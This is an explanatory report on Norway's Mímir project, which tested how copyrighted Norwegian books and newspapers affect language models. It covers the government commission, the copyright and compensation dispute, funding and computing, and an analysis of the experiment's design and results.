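# The Mímir project: how Norway commissioned, funded and staffed a test of copyrighted text in language models

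## Why the government commissioned the project, autumn 2023

Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality commissioned the Mímir project to measure how much copyrighted books and newspapers improve large language models for Norwegian. The ministry wanted a factual basis for deciding whether the state should compensate rights holders, meaning the authors, translators, publishers, journalists and media companies that own the copyright in the texts. The National Library of Norway (Nasjonalbiblioteket), a state agency under the ministry, led the work with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) during the first half of 2024.

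### What a language model learns from text

A large language model is a program that predicts and produces text. Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine its output, and they usually hold random values before training. During training, the program takes a passage, cut into words and pieces of words, and computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the piece that the author actually wrote more probable. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model acquires grammar rules and facts without anyone entering them, because they improve its predictions. For example, the gender of a Norwegian noun helps narrow down the next word, and so does information about which town lies on which fjord.

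The output therefore depends heavily on the training text, and there is not much of it in Norwegian. Norway has about five and a half million people, who divide their writing between two official standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), the research paper that came out of Mímir, describes a collection of about 40 billion words without publisher-controlled books and newspapers. It reached that size only with the addition of Swedish, Danish, Icelandic and English text. Protected books and newspapers from the library and its partners could add roughly 26 billion words, so anyone building a Norwegian model had an obvious reason to want them.

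By 2023 several Norwegian institutions wanted to build a Norwegian language model. In May of that year Sven Størmer Thaulow, technology and data chief of the media group Schibsted, asked media executives in Bergen to join an effort already under way, according to NTNU's *We need a Norwegian language model* (2023). Svein Arne Brygfjeld, the National Library's special adviser on AI, asked in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* whether Norway could risk depending entirely on technology companies in other parts of the world. The writers' organisations largely shared this worry. They supported a Norwegian model and wanted to be paid for their part in it.

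### The library's collection

Norway's legal deposit law requires publishers to give the National Library copies of what they publish. The library received 9,231 book titles in digital form in 2023 and another 9,453 in physical form, according to its annual report (Nasjonalbiblioteket, *Årsrapport 2023*, 2024). In 2005 it decided to digitise its entire collection, including old holdings, so few places in the world now have such a complete machine-readable record of one language. According to de la Rosa and colleagues, the library has digital copies of nearly every book in Norwegian and about 85% of all newspapers ever produced in Norway.

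Deposit gives the library a copy of a work but does not transfer the copyright. To put protected books online, the library has had to make agreements with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of authors' and publishers' associations. Their Bokhylla ("bookshelf") agreement, which they extended in 2023, gave readers in Norway access to some 400,000 books published up to and including 2005. It covers reading, and rights holders cited it as their example when they argued that AI training could be licensed the same way.

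The library also developed language technology itself. It had worked with language models for several years and maintained the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, a large text collection for training them. Nasjonalbiblioteket describes two editions of the corpus, a basic one open to everybody and an extended one with copyrighted material, which researchers could use within the law.

### What the law allowed

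Those limits were unclear in 2023. Copyright in Norway lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so it covers most writing in contemporary Norwegian. It gives the rights holder the exclusive right to copy a work, and training a model begins with copying. The legal term for this kind of use is text and data mining, which Brambani describes in *AI aspects related to the implementation of the DSM Directive* as gathering large quantities of material, extracting data from it and recombining the data to find patterns.

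The European Union's Digital Single Market Directive of 2019 set rules for text and data mining. Article 3 permits it for scientific research. Article 4 permits it for other purposes, including commercial ones, unless the rights holder has reserved the work against it. Norway had not yet written either article into its Copyright Act (*åndsverkloven*), although Denmark had, as Ørstavik noted in *Tilgang til data for maskinlæring*, a set of slides on machine learning and copyright. The Ministry of Culture and Equality (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet) put its own proposal, *Høringsnotat om endringer i åndsverkloven mv* (2023), out for consultation on 22 November 2023, with a deadline of 15 March 2024. Sixteen days after the consultation opened, while it was still revising the rules, the ministry commissioned Mímir, whose results it would use.

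Researchers had some legal footing in the meantime. De la Rosa and colleagues refer to provisions in the existing Act that allow research on language technology and data mining, though they do not cite a section. They also obtained the rights holders' consent, so the project never had to test how far those provisions reached. The library also had older agreements for some newspapers, which varied but came under the heading *Språkteknologiformål* (Language Technology Use). The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), the project's final report, describes their common emphasis on linguistic structure, the words and how they fit together, over intellectual content, an emphasis that suits a spelling checker better than a program that can write an article.

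Once a model's parameters are public, other people can build products on them, and its use is no longer limited to research. The writers' organisations expected this to happen. A model may also reproduce passages from its training text, and the fiction writers' association wanted regulation to prevent it from reproducing more than the ordinary right of quotation permits. De la Rosa and colleagues stated that the models containing the protected material would be used only for the study and would not be made public.

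Three of the writers' organisations took a much stricter view of the law. They told the government, in nearly identical words, that training on protected works without an agreement was illegal, and that only the individual writer, or an organisation to which the writer belonged, could transfer the right. The organisations were one party to a dispute, and their position does not obviously allow for the research provisions on which the Mímir researchers relied. It explains why they saw payment as a condition to be settled before training started.

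### The rights holders' demand

On 27 April 2023, seven organisations of writers, translators, dramatists and critics wrote to the Ministry of Culture and Equality to ask for a meeting on AI and copyright, according to *Leiarbrev august 2023* (2023), a newsletter from Den norske Forfatterforening, the association of fiction authors. They expected the meeting at the end of August. The association also wanted the government to renew its 2020 AI strategy, with strong protection of copyrighted work at the centre.

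In the autumn, NBU, the association of children's and young adult authors, linked the request to the library in its submission on the 2024 state budget, *Innspill til Statsbudsjettet 2024 kapitler fordelt til familie og kulturkomiteen* (2023). NBU named the library's language bank and AI laboratory, asked for money to assess the copyright side of training on Norwegian literature, and insisted that all such use be compensated. The ministry ordered a fairly similar study some weeks later, but NBU had treated compensation as settled and wanted the study in addition to it.

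On 27 November, NBU (2023) reported that the writers' organisations had proposed earmarking NOK 100 million in the 2024 budget so that research and technology groups could negotiate agreements with authors. The authors' union Forfatterforbundet and NFFO (2023), the association of non-fiction writers and translators, repeated the figure three days later. They based it on the library remuneration, the state's payment to authors for the use of their books in public libraries, which was NOK 164.2 million in the 2024 budget. They thought a lower sum was reasonable for a trial period in which only a limited group of users would have access.

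Under the mechanism the three had worked out, universities and research institutions would apply for the money, or one representative would receive it for all of them, and the authors' organisations would have a say in the allocation. The agreements could go through Kopinor under section 63 of the Copyright Act, which covers extended collective licences. Such a licence lets an agreement with a representative organisation bind authors who are not its members, so hundreds of thousands of owners would not have to be found individually. Any author could withdraw. Forfatterforbundet also wanted a second stage, in which commercial users of the model would pay for a licence, and NBU wanted payment for past unlawful use.

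Other organisations named no sum. In *Ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), the publishers' association Forleggerforeningen asked for a rule that training on protected works requires an agreement, and for developers to disclose which works they use. Its members account for about 85% of Norwegian publishing turnover. Den norske Forfatterforening insisted on payment for every use of a work in AI training and on a way for authors to opt out. Kopinor's *Innspill til nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023) called for concrete action to reach agreements and cited the Bokhylla agreement as proof that the method worked. In November, authors and publishers drafted an addendum to their standard contract to protect works until a collective arrangement for AI training was in place. Den norske Forfatterforening published it in *Tilleggsprotokoll fra 2024 om regulering av KI* (2024).

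### Two accounts of how the project began

The National Library of Norway says Mímir began with this pressure. It writes that "the right-holders organization of Norway" contacted the government in November 2023 to demand compensation for the use of its material in training generative AI, and that the government then asked the library for data to support the negotiations. The library does not name the organisation. The singular would fit Kopinor, which had 23 member associations of authors and publishers and was already in contact with the culture ministry about the new copyright rules. But de la Rosa and colleagues, several of whom also signed the project report, refer to several organisations "representing publishing houses across the country", which sounds more like the publishers' association.

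The submissions from late November don't settle the question, because they belong to a different process, the government's work on a new digitalisation strategy, which the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development was responsible for. They do show what the rights holders wanted in those weeks, and NBU's wording implies that the proposal for NOK 100 million predated its submission. Whether the culture ministry received the same proposal, and from whom, is unknown.

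The ministry itself gave another reason in its letter to the library of 8 December 2023. The letter opens by referring to "the dialogue with the National Library" about generative AI and to issues the library had raised about copyrighted material in training, and it mentions no demand from anyone else. NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content* (2024) reproduces the letter in English.

The letter is better evidence of the ministry's stated reason than the project report, because it dates from the decision itself and the report came more than half a year later. Still, the two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. The library held the texts and built models, and it could not release a model based on recent books without knowing its legal position, so it had good reason to raise the question. The rights holders had been writing to the ministry since April. Their demand would explain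 why a letter about a research project ends with compensation, which a library asking only about access would have had little need to mention.

### The letter of 8 December

In the first item, the ministry asked the library to start a coordinated research and development project on "the value of copyright-protected material" in training Norwegian generative language models. It did not define value, which could mean better performance on tests or an amount in kroner. A gain in performance does not by itself translate into an amount in kroner. When the partners met in January, they chose to look at performance, meaning whether models become better with copyrighted content in the training data.

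The ministry asked the library to invite relevant Norwegian research groups and let it choose which ones. The library was also to invite authors' and publishers' organisations to "follow" the project, a weaker role than the writers had asked for. It is unclear whether this invitation included newspapers. Nasjonalbiblioteket's Norwegian summary of the assignment uses the word *forleggjar*, which normally means a book publisher, but it also mentions rights holders in general. Newspapers would make up a large part of the material, and the licence the state eventually bought was for newspapers.

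The last item concerned payment. The ministry asked the library to use the results to consider the grounds for a *possible* compensation scheme, and *possibly* develop a proposal for one. Some later descriptions omit these qualifications. The library's director, Aslak Sira Myhre, wrote in the annual report that the library had received a mandate to propose a scheme. The English project report refers to "these negotiations" and to a compensation scheme as the goal, whereas the Norwegian version, Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Mímir-prosjektet* (2024), puts *eventuelle* ("possible") before both.

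The writers had proposed money in the budget first, then agreements, then training, but the ministry wanted the training first, as an experiment, and would consider payment once it had the results. It promised no sum and did not indicate who would pay, which works a scheme might cover, or whether it would apply to past use. It also did not address what should happen if the texts made little difference to the models. That result would weaken the case for payment as the ministry saw it, but not as the writers saw it, because they based their claim on the use itself.

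The assignment was also awkward for the library, which wanted to use the texts and now had to advise the state on paying for them. According to NTNU, the partners partly addressed this in January by keeping the compensation scheme outside the joint project. The universities would help measure the effect of the texts, and the library alone would be responsible for any proposal about compensation.

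## Who paid and who did the work, January to July 2024

The partners appear never to have published a total cost for Mímir. The closest figure to a budget is an extra NOK 3 million that the ministry included in the National Library's 2024 grant for Norwegian language technology in general. Much of what the project used came from outside the culture budget, including researchers at two universities and supercomputer time.

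### The extra NOK 3 million

Norwegian ministries send each of their agencies a yearly grant letter setting out its budget and tasks. The Ministry of Culture and Equality's letter to the National Library of 17 January 2024, *Statsbudsjettet 2024*, gave the library NOK 762.3 million for running costs. That included an extra NOK 3 million, about 0.4% of the total, for its work on infrastructure for language technology in Norwegian. The ministry wanted AI development to start from Norwegian language and content, and Norwegian language models to stay within copyright law and agreements. In the same paragraph of the letter, it reminded the library of the commission of 8 December.

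The ministry evidently regarded Mímir as part of the work that the money would support, but it did not set aside any of the NOK 3 million for the project. The library could have spent the money on text collections or other models. Further on, the letter describes the increase as money for developing Norwegian language models, again without naming Mímir. The 2024 budget proposition can hardly have contained a price for the project, because the government presents its budget in October, two months before the ministry commissioned Mímir. The letter does not make clear whether the increase was already in that proposition or came later, before parliament dealt with the ministry's budget on 19 December.

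Under a general rule in the letter, the library had to cover everything it planned for 2024 within its grant, including activities it started that year. It therefore paid for its own share of Mímir from its ordinary budget, whether or not it used the NOK 3 million.

The National Library of Norway's *Årsrapport 2024* gives no cost for the project either. It describes Mímir at some length and reports the assignment as completed, but the accounts sort spending by type, such as wages, rent and equipment. Staff time on Mímir would be included in the total wage bill of NOK 426 million. The report does give a figure for WebData, a project to make archived Norwegian websites available to researchers, which received NOK 25 million from the Research Council of Norway. Mímir apparently never had an outside grant of this kind.

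By the report's figures, wages at the library averaged about NOK 873,000 per full-time position in 2024, so the NOK 3 million increase would have paid roughly seven people for six months. Eight library employees are named on the project report, but two of them, the director and the head of IT, can't have worked on the project full time. The increase could therefore have covered most or all of the library's wages for the project, but not the universities' wages or the computers. The library also finished the year with NOK 22.4 million of its operating budget unspent, partly because new buildings were late, so Mímir does not seem to have strained its finances.

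### The ministries

The Ministry of Culture and Equality commissioned the project, funded the library and received the final report. The partners often describe Mímir as an initiative of the Norwegian government, and the library's annual report names both the ministry and the government as its clients, but all the known instructions came from the ministry.

A new Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance opened on 1 January 2024, four days before the partners agreed on the project. It became responsible for national AI policy, but neither the project report nor the library's annual report describes any role for it in Mímir. It later hired the consultancy Agenda Kaupang and Simula Research Laboratory to map how language models were being developed and used in Norway. Agenda Kaupang's *Fra ord til økosystem* (2025) found that a few institutions, mostly public and academic, dominated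 the development of Norwegian models, and that the state's efforts were fragmented and poorly coordinated. Mímir is a partial exception because it brought the main institutions together on one task, although the ministry that ordered it did not control the universities or most of the machines.

Institutions funded by the Ministry of Education and Research carried a large part of Mímir's cost, though the ministry has no recorded role in commissioning or steering the project. The ministry provides most of the universities' basic funding, and its agency for shared services, Sikt, owns Sigma2, the company that runs Norway's national supercomputing for researchers. The Research Council of Norway finances Sigma2 together with four universities, including Oslo and NTNU. Those two universities contributed to Mímir through both their own staff and their share of Sigma2's funding.

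### Computing power

Training a language model requires many specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), working in parallel for days or weeks. Researchers measure their use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Mímir used about 270,000 GPU-hours to train 17 models, according to the National Library of Norway. That is equivalent to about 60 chips running day and night for six months.

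Most of this capacity came from LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that the European Union and a group of countries including Norway funded jointly. It is one of the most powerful in Europe, and Sigma2 manages Norway's share of its time. The project report also lists NTNU's own cluster, Idun, and Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025) calls access to high-performance computing a cornerstone of the project but mentions only LUMI, which could give the impression that all 17 models were trained there.

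The computing time listed in a table in De la Rosa and colleagues' research paper adds up to about 234,000 hours. Roughly 205,000 of these, or close to 88%, were on AMD chips of the kind that LUMI uses, which agrees with the library's statement that most of the training took place on LUMI. The project report gives a total of 270,000 hours, some 36,000 more than the table, but does not break it down. Trial runs, or runs that failed and had to be restarted, might account for the difference if the table leaves them out, but this is a guess. LUMI did most of the work under either total.

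None of the partners put a price on the computing. If none of the extra NOK 3 million had gone to wages, it would have paid for 270,000 hours of computing only at about 11 kroner (roughly one US dollar) an hour or less. The project depended on capacity that Norway had already paid for as research infrastructure. When the state decided to have the library produce language models permanently, it did allocate money for computing. According to Brygfjeld, the 2025 budget included NOK 20 million for computing through Sigma2.

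Google's contribution is somewhat at odds with the wish for independence from foreign technology companies. The free chips were useful to a project with only six months and no hardware budget of its own, though they were a minor part of the total, judging by the table.

### The division of labour

The National Library told NorwAI, the AI research centre at NTNU, about the assignment at a meeting on 20 December 2023, and suggested that they work with the Language Technology Group (LTG) at the University of Oslo. On 5 January 2024 the library's director, Aslak Sira Myhre, and professors Erik Velldal of LTG and Jon Atle Gulla of NorwAI agreed to run a joint project until the summer. They named it after Mímir, a figure in Norse mythology known for his wisdom.

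According to NTNU, the agreement was that the library would produce two collections of training text, one with copyrighted content and one without. LTG and NorwAI would decide which models to train and which tests would show whether the copyrighted content made them better. The library had its own interest in the texts, so it was sensible to have others decide how to measure their value.

In practice the separation was probably looser. The project report credits all three institutions jointly and does not state who trained which models. It names eight people from the library, three from NTNU and six from Oslo (seven in the revised English version, which adds Petter Mæhlum). Javier de la Rosa of the library was also the first author of the research paper. The library therefore took a considerable part in the research as well as supplying the data. The universities were still responsible for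 choosing the models and tests, and there is no sign that the library overruled them.

Several of the library's contributors, including de la Rosa, worked in its AI lab, a small group that had trained language models on the collection before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The lab had also adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to Norwegian. According to Agenda Kaupang, models developed in Norway have had limited practical use, with the library's Whisper model the only exception. The project saved time by reusing methods for preparing text from the lab's earlier work on the Norwegian Colossal Corpus.

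For that preparation, the library had to combine web pages, material from media companies and its own scanned books and newspapers, convert everything to one format, clean it and remove duplicates. Each document also needed metadata, such as its language and type, so that the researchers could separate fiction from non-fiction or keep other languages from outweighing Norwegian. The larger of the two collections contained 125 million documents. Few institutions could have assembled it in a few months, and the library was able to only because it had spent almost two decades digitising and cataloguing.

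The universities had few existing tests of what a language model can do in Norwegian, so the project had to develop many of its own while training the models. LTG and NorwAI received no published grant for this work. Brygfjeld wrote in March 2025 that the two groups had contributed "substantial voluntary resources" to what he considered a national effort, but he gave no figure in hours or kroner. "Voluntary" presumably means that the groups used staff paid by the universities or from other research funds, and that the library did not fully reimburse them. Brygfjeld worked for the institution that benefited, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the others gave.

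NTNU described the three groups as the most active in Norway in this field. The two university groups had their own reasons to take part. Mímir let them work with texts that are normally closed to them, and they gained new tests for Norwegian and a record of joint work with the library. They and the library later applied to the Research Council for a centre for language modelling.

### What the rights holders did

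The annual report confirms that the library invited the authors' and publishers' organisations, as the ministry had asked. Newspapers also took part. According to Brygfjeld, rights holders from the newspaper and literary sectors followed the work closely through meetings, where they could also influence it to some extent. He says this involvement was meant to prepare for later negotiations.

Neither he nor the project report lists who came to the meetings. Kopinor probably took part, since it later signed an agreement with the library on behalf of the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL). In 2024, MBL coordinated a separate project on generative AI, copyright and the news media. Its steering group included the journalists' union NJ, the editors' association Norsk Redaktørforening and the trade press association Fagpressen. Brygfjeld wrote the first part of that project's report,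 an overview of the data that developers use to train language models. Kopinor was also running its own AI project at the time. The library and the press organisations were clearly in regular contact that year, but this does not show that all four followed Mímir.

The available accounts are also too brief to establish what the rights holders influenced. They had an interest in a result that showed their texts to be valuable, so it would matter if they had helped to choose the tests. Under the January agreement, the universities were to choose them, and none of the people named in the project report represented the rights holders. The rights holders may have had more influence over how the texts were handled than over the measurements.

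The rights holders' most important contribution was their consent to the use of the works in the study, which De la Rosa and colleagues report. The protected books alone came to 492,281 documents, according to the National Library of Norway, so the library can hardly have asked every author, and most of the consent must have come through organisations. That consent may not have covered writers who belonged to no organisation, or all of the roughly 96,000 translated books, in which a foreign author often has rights alongside the Norwegian translator. The research provisions in the Copyright Act, on which the project also relied, may have covered these cases.

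Neither the project report nor the annual report mentions any payment for the use of the texts, so the writers' organisations apparently did not get the money they had asked for in advance. The rights holders had some reason to accept this, because the models would stay inside the study and a favourable result, though not certain, would strengthen their position when the state considered compensation.

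Some media companies supplied text directly, adding to the newspapers that Nasjonalbiblioteket already held through legal deposit. The library's examples are the public broadcaster NRK, the commercial broadcaster TV 2, and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted. Amedia owns many of Norway's local newspapers, and Schibsted's titles included *Aftenposten* and *VG*, two of the largest national ones. The report does not describe the terms of supply. The companies could expect to use a good Norwegian model in their own work, but they also owned text for which the state might have to pay.

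### Six months

The final report was due on 1 July 2024. The ministry's letter, as NTNU reproduces it, contains no deadline, so the partners may have set the date themselves or agreed it in later talks with the ministry. They had slightly less than six months from the January agreement to do everything from collecting the text to writing up the results. In April NTNU reported that the project was well under way and that training was in progress on both Idun and LUMI. The first version of the project report is dated 5 July, four days after the deadline. A Norwegian version followed on 8 August and a revised English one on 24 October.

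According to the report, this timetable influenced every decision. The clearest example is how the partners compared different kinds of text, such as fiction, non-fiction and newspapers. They took a model they had already trained without the protected books and newspapers, and gave copies of it a short period of extra training on one kind of text at a time. They could instead have removed one kind, such as fiction, from the full collection, trained a new model from scratch on the rest and measured how much worse it was. The extra training needed far less computing power, but the report acknowledges that it exaggerates the effect of each kind of text, because that kind makes up all of the extra training instead of a small part of a mixture. The partners estimated that properly comparing the two methods would require about five times the computing power.

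## What the experiment tested and found

The Mímir partners trained language models on two collections of text, one with protected Norwegian books and newspapers and one without, and compared the models on 28 tasks. The model trained from scratch with the protected texts scored 6.73% higher on average. Newspapers and non-fiction seem to account for most of that gain, while extra training on fiction lowered the average slightly. The difference was much smaller when the researchers started from an existing foreign model.

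### The two collections

The smaller collection, base, held 40.1 billion words in about 60 million documents, including Wikipedia and pages from the open web. The larger one, extended, held 82.1 billion words in about 125 million documents. According to the National Library of Norway, it contained everything in base plus the copyrighted books and newspapers.

Base contained copyrighted text, because it included web pages, and copyright normally covers a web page from the moment somebody writes it, whether or not a publisher is involved. Nasjonalbiblioteket's Norwegian version of the project report describes base as *i hovedsak* ("mainly") without copyrighted content. The English version leaves out "mainly" but has a footnote about the older Language Technology Use agreements, so base probably also included some newspapers that those agreements covered. In the final version of their paper,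 which appeared at a conference in Tallinn in March 2025, de la Rosa and colleagues use the term "publisher-controlled" works, presumably for this reason. That term fits the experiment better, because every model learned from copyrighted web text and only some also had the publishers' books and newspapers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how good a Norwegian model would be without any copyrighted text.

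The collections also differ by more than the protected works. Extended has 42.0 billion more words than base, but the protected books and newspapers account for only 26.1 billion of them. The other 15.9 billion or so, 38% of the addition, are in some 18 million other documents, which the project report does not break down. Most of this extra text may be Swedish, Danish and English, because the partners balanced the languages and a collection with more Norwegian had room for more of the others. The report also doesn't explain why the 26.1 billion figure is about a billion lower than the sum of the separate totals for books (18.1 billion) and newspapers (9.0 billion).

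### Seventeen models

All the models had 7 billion parameters and the internal design of Mistral 7B, a model the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. The researchers first trained four core models. Two started from scratch, with random parameter values, and one was trained on base and the other on extended. The other two were warm-started, meaning that they began with Mistral 7B's finished parameters and continued training on base or extended.

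Each core model trained for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words each, or roughly 160 billion words in all. Both collections were smaller than that, so training went through the base collection about four times and the extended collection about twice.

The researchers trained the next nine models to compare kinds of text. They copied the base model trained from scratch and gave each copy another 10,000 steps, about 25 billion words, on a different subset of the protected works. The subsets were newspapers, all books, fiction, non-fiction, books originally written in Norwegian, translated books, and three combinations of books with newspapers.

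The last four models were versions of the core models with instruction tuning, a short final round of training on examples of requests and good answers. This round used 5,000 examples, repeated four times. It improved all four models by a similar amount, so the National Library of Norway concluded that the differences between them came from the main training.

### Twenty-eight tasks

The researchers grouped the tasks into nine skills. Eight of these were reading comprehension, summarisation, translation, general knowledge, Norwegian grammar, commonsense reasoning, recognising the emotional tone of a text, and producing output that was truthful and free of bias against particular groups. For the ninth, "variation and readability", the researchers measured how much the model's own writing repeated itself, the average length of its sentences and the proportion of long words.

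A model that has only learned to continue text often does better if the prompt contains a few solved examples. The researchers therefore ran the tasks with zero, one, four and sixteen examples, tried several wordings of each prompt, and kept each model's best score on each task. This makes a model less likely to score poorly just because a prompt didn't suit it, but the best of many attempts is partly luck and tends to be higher than the score a user would get from a single prompt.

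They then averaged the scores. The tasks use different scales, such as the share of correct answers or the overlap between a model's translation and a human one, and the library's report warns that adding up such scores has drawbacks. An average percentage gain can also depend heavily on tasks where the base model did badly, because a small improvement on a low score is a large percentage gain.

### The gains over base

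The National Library of Norway reported these average changes from the base model trained from scratch:

| Protected text added | Size of the addition | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| All of extended (trained from scratch) | 42.0 billion words | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion words | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion words | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion words | +5.51% |
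| Non-fiction books | 12.4 billion words | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion words | −1.40% |

The top row comes from a core model, so its 42.0 billion words include the 15.9 billion that are not protected books or newspapers. The other rows come from copies of the base model that received extra training.

Newspapers improved the average about twice as much as non-fiction books did, despite containing fewer words. Adding non-fiction books to the newspapers made hardly any difference, and adding the Norwegian-language books, which include fiction, gave a lower result than newspapers alone. The library said that non-fictional content seemed to account for much of the benefit.

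The library also ranked the four core models on each of nine skills. Of the two models trained from scratch, extended ranked above base on all nine. This is probably the project's strongest evidence that the larger collection made a better model, because one model would be unlikely to rank higher every time by chance, even though some of the skills overlap.

The project report contains no tests of statistical significance. It describes 17 different models, so the researchers trained each version only once, and two models trained on the same text can differ somewhat because of random starting values and document order. A Swiss experiment gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained three English models on nearly the same web text. The models averaged 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 over ten tests, although their scores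 on one of the tests ranged from 52.2 to 57.5. If Norwegian averages are about as stable, a gain of 6.73% is too large to be due to chance. The gap between 6.52% and 6.37% is too small to be meaningful, and the loss of 1.40% for fiction could easily have come out differently in a second run.

### Starting from Mistral

The two warm-started models had the best results overall. In the library's ranking, the one with the protected works did better on four skills, the one without them did better on three, and they tied on two. The report calls the difference between the two models "very small" and says more testing is needed to find out whether it is significant.

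The discussion of these models does not match the ranking table. The warm-started base model is best at Norwegian language in the text but third in the table, where the warm-started extended model is first. The extended model leads on fairness and truthfulness in the text, but in the table it is joint last and the base model is first. The two results may have been swapped by mistake. The same contradictions appear in the Norwegian version and remain in the revised English version of October 2024. They do not affect the overall finding, but they make the passage an unreliable basis for choosing a model for a particular task.

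The small difference has two possible explanations. One is that Mistral 7B had already learned a great deal from its original training, most of it in English, which left less for the Norwegian books and newspapers to add. Much of what a model learns about facts and reasoning carries over to another language. The other is that Mistral's training text already included protected books and articles, perhaps even some Norwegian ones, so even the warm-started base model had learned from such material. Mistral AI has not disclosed its training data, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The library's English report says that the warm-started models are "not fully auditable" for this reason, while the Norwegian one says that the conclusions about them are less certain.

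This limits what can be concluded from the 6.73%. Training from scratch is expensive, and developers who want a model for a small language often continue training an existing one. Mímir found little measurable benefit from the protected works in models trained that way. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), the licence that followed, states that Mímir "established the substantial value" of such material. That is reasonable for the models trained from scratch, but not for the warm-started ones.

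Starting from Mistral, a mainly English model, helped with some tasks, but the library found that it harmed others. The extended model trained from scratch came first in summarisation, and the warm-started base model came last in variation and readability.

### More text or better text

The National Library of Norway thought the protected works helped because editors had worked on them, which probably made them of higher quality than web text. The comparison between base and extended doesn't establish this. Extended had twice as many words, so its model saw more new text in the same number of steps. Twice as much ordinary web text might also have produced a better model.

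Training on the same text four times may not be a serious handicap. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) chose four passes when they trained a model on Swedish journalism for *Reading the News*, because earlier research had found that number effective. Repetition may therefore explain only a small part of the gain, but Mímir did not measure its effect.

The researchers could have tested the explanation by adding 42 billion words of unprotected Norwegian text to base, if that much had been available. Since it wasn't, comparing base with extended makes sense for a ministry deciding whether the works are useful, whatever caused the gain. The comparison is much weaker evidence that editing or literary quality caused it. The fiction result also counts against a simple version of that idea, because novels are edited at least as carefully as newspapers.

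Other research casts some doubt on the importance of newspapers. Fan and colleagues removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from a collection of English web text, and the average score of models trained on it fell only from 42.8 to 42.6. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the amount of training did not affect the comparison. Fan and colleagues suggest that other sites had republished the articles or contained the same facts.

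It is doubtful whether this applies to Norwegian. The news sites made up only about 4% of the English collection, whereas protected books and newspapers were almost a third of the extended collection. A fact from an American newspaper is likely to appear on many other sites, but a decision by a Norwegian municipal council may appear only in the local paper. The Swiss models were also smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters. Still, the English result is a reason not to assume that newspapers are valuable for every language model. The size of the benefit may depend on how much other text exists in the language.

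### The missing control

The nine models trained on subsets had 10,000 more training steps than the base model with which the library compared them, so some of their improvement may have come from the additional training and not from the particular text. To find out, the researchers would have needed to train another copy of the base model for 10,000 steps on more of the same general text. None of the 17 models was such a control, which would have added only about 3% to the total number of steps in the main training and the subset runs.

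Fan and colleagues included this control in a similar experiment. They took a partly trained model and kept training one copy on the same general text, and others on that text with news, medical or scientific pages mixed in. The news made no consistent difference, but medical pages helped a model that had already been trained for a long time, raising its score on one set of biomedical questions from 61.4 to 63.0. The control allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the medical pages from that of further training.

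For Mímir, the missing control mainly affects the size of the gains from subsets. The figures of 6.37% for newspapers and 3.22% for non-fiction may be too high. The ranking of the subsets is more reliable, because all nine models had the same amount of extra training. The 6.73% gain for extended is unaffected, since that model had as many steps as base. The fiction model scored 1.40% below base despite having more training, and the true loss is larger if more general text would have improved base.

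The amount of repetition also varied, because the library wanted every subset model to train on the same number of words and so repeated the small subsets more often. The library reports over five passes for fiction and translated books and about two for newspapers, though its own word counts suggest nearly five for fiction and nearly three for newspapers. By either count, the fiction model trained on each text more times than the newspaper model did. The library said it was uncertain whether the results would be the same if all the subsets were cut to an equal size.

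A model can also lose old abilities when all its new training text is of one kind, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Borggren and colleagues continued training a small Mistral model on 14.6 million articles from the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, where one of them works. The model's average score fell from 39.7 to 37.0, even though the tests covered editorial tasks such as writing headlines. When they mixed in computer code, English and general Swedish text, which made up 30% of the total, the average rose to 41.5.

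Mímir's newspaper model improved without such a mixture. It started from a less capable model, which perhaps had less ability to lose, and its tests were different. But given the Swedish result, it is risky to conclude that a type of text is harmful because a model got worse after training only on that text. The same text might help as a small part of a mixture, which is how a developer would normally use it.

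The National Library of Norway recognised most of this problem when it suggested removing one kind of text at a time from extended instead.

### Fiction

The fiction model produced the most varied text of all the subset models but had the worst results in grammar and punctuation. The library called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist and playwright who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and whose prose can run on for pages without a full stop. Training on 25 billion words of fiction may well make a model's writing livelier and less likely to follow the comma rules taught in school. Whether that makes the model worse depends on what it is used for.

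The library acknowledged that Mímir had no proper test of creative writing. Judging a story usually requires human readers, and the researchers had none for this purpose. The library thought its selection of tests might therefore favour commercially valuable tasks and work that is easy to automate. The selection gave newspapers and non-fiction an advantage, since many of the tasks involve facts, summaries and standard written language.

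Studies of English models also suggest that they learn things from fiction that an average score can hide. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early Google language model that learns by guessing hidden words. One version was trained with novels and the other without. On text from Wikipedia, the version without novels guessed correctly 65% of the time and the version with them 63%. Fiction also lowered the total score slightly in Mímir. But the novels improved BERT's guesses for words such as "you" and "could", which are common when people talk to each other or consider what might happen.

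The researchers also added the fiction at the end of training, and the timing may matter. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each piece of text moved the parameters towards their final values in 18 training runs of English models. Literature had more influence early in training, while science and technology had more towards the end. This suggests that novels might have been more useful in the original mixture than in a separate final stage, but the method does not measure how well models perform, and nobody has tried it on the Mímir models.

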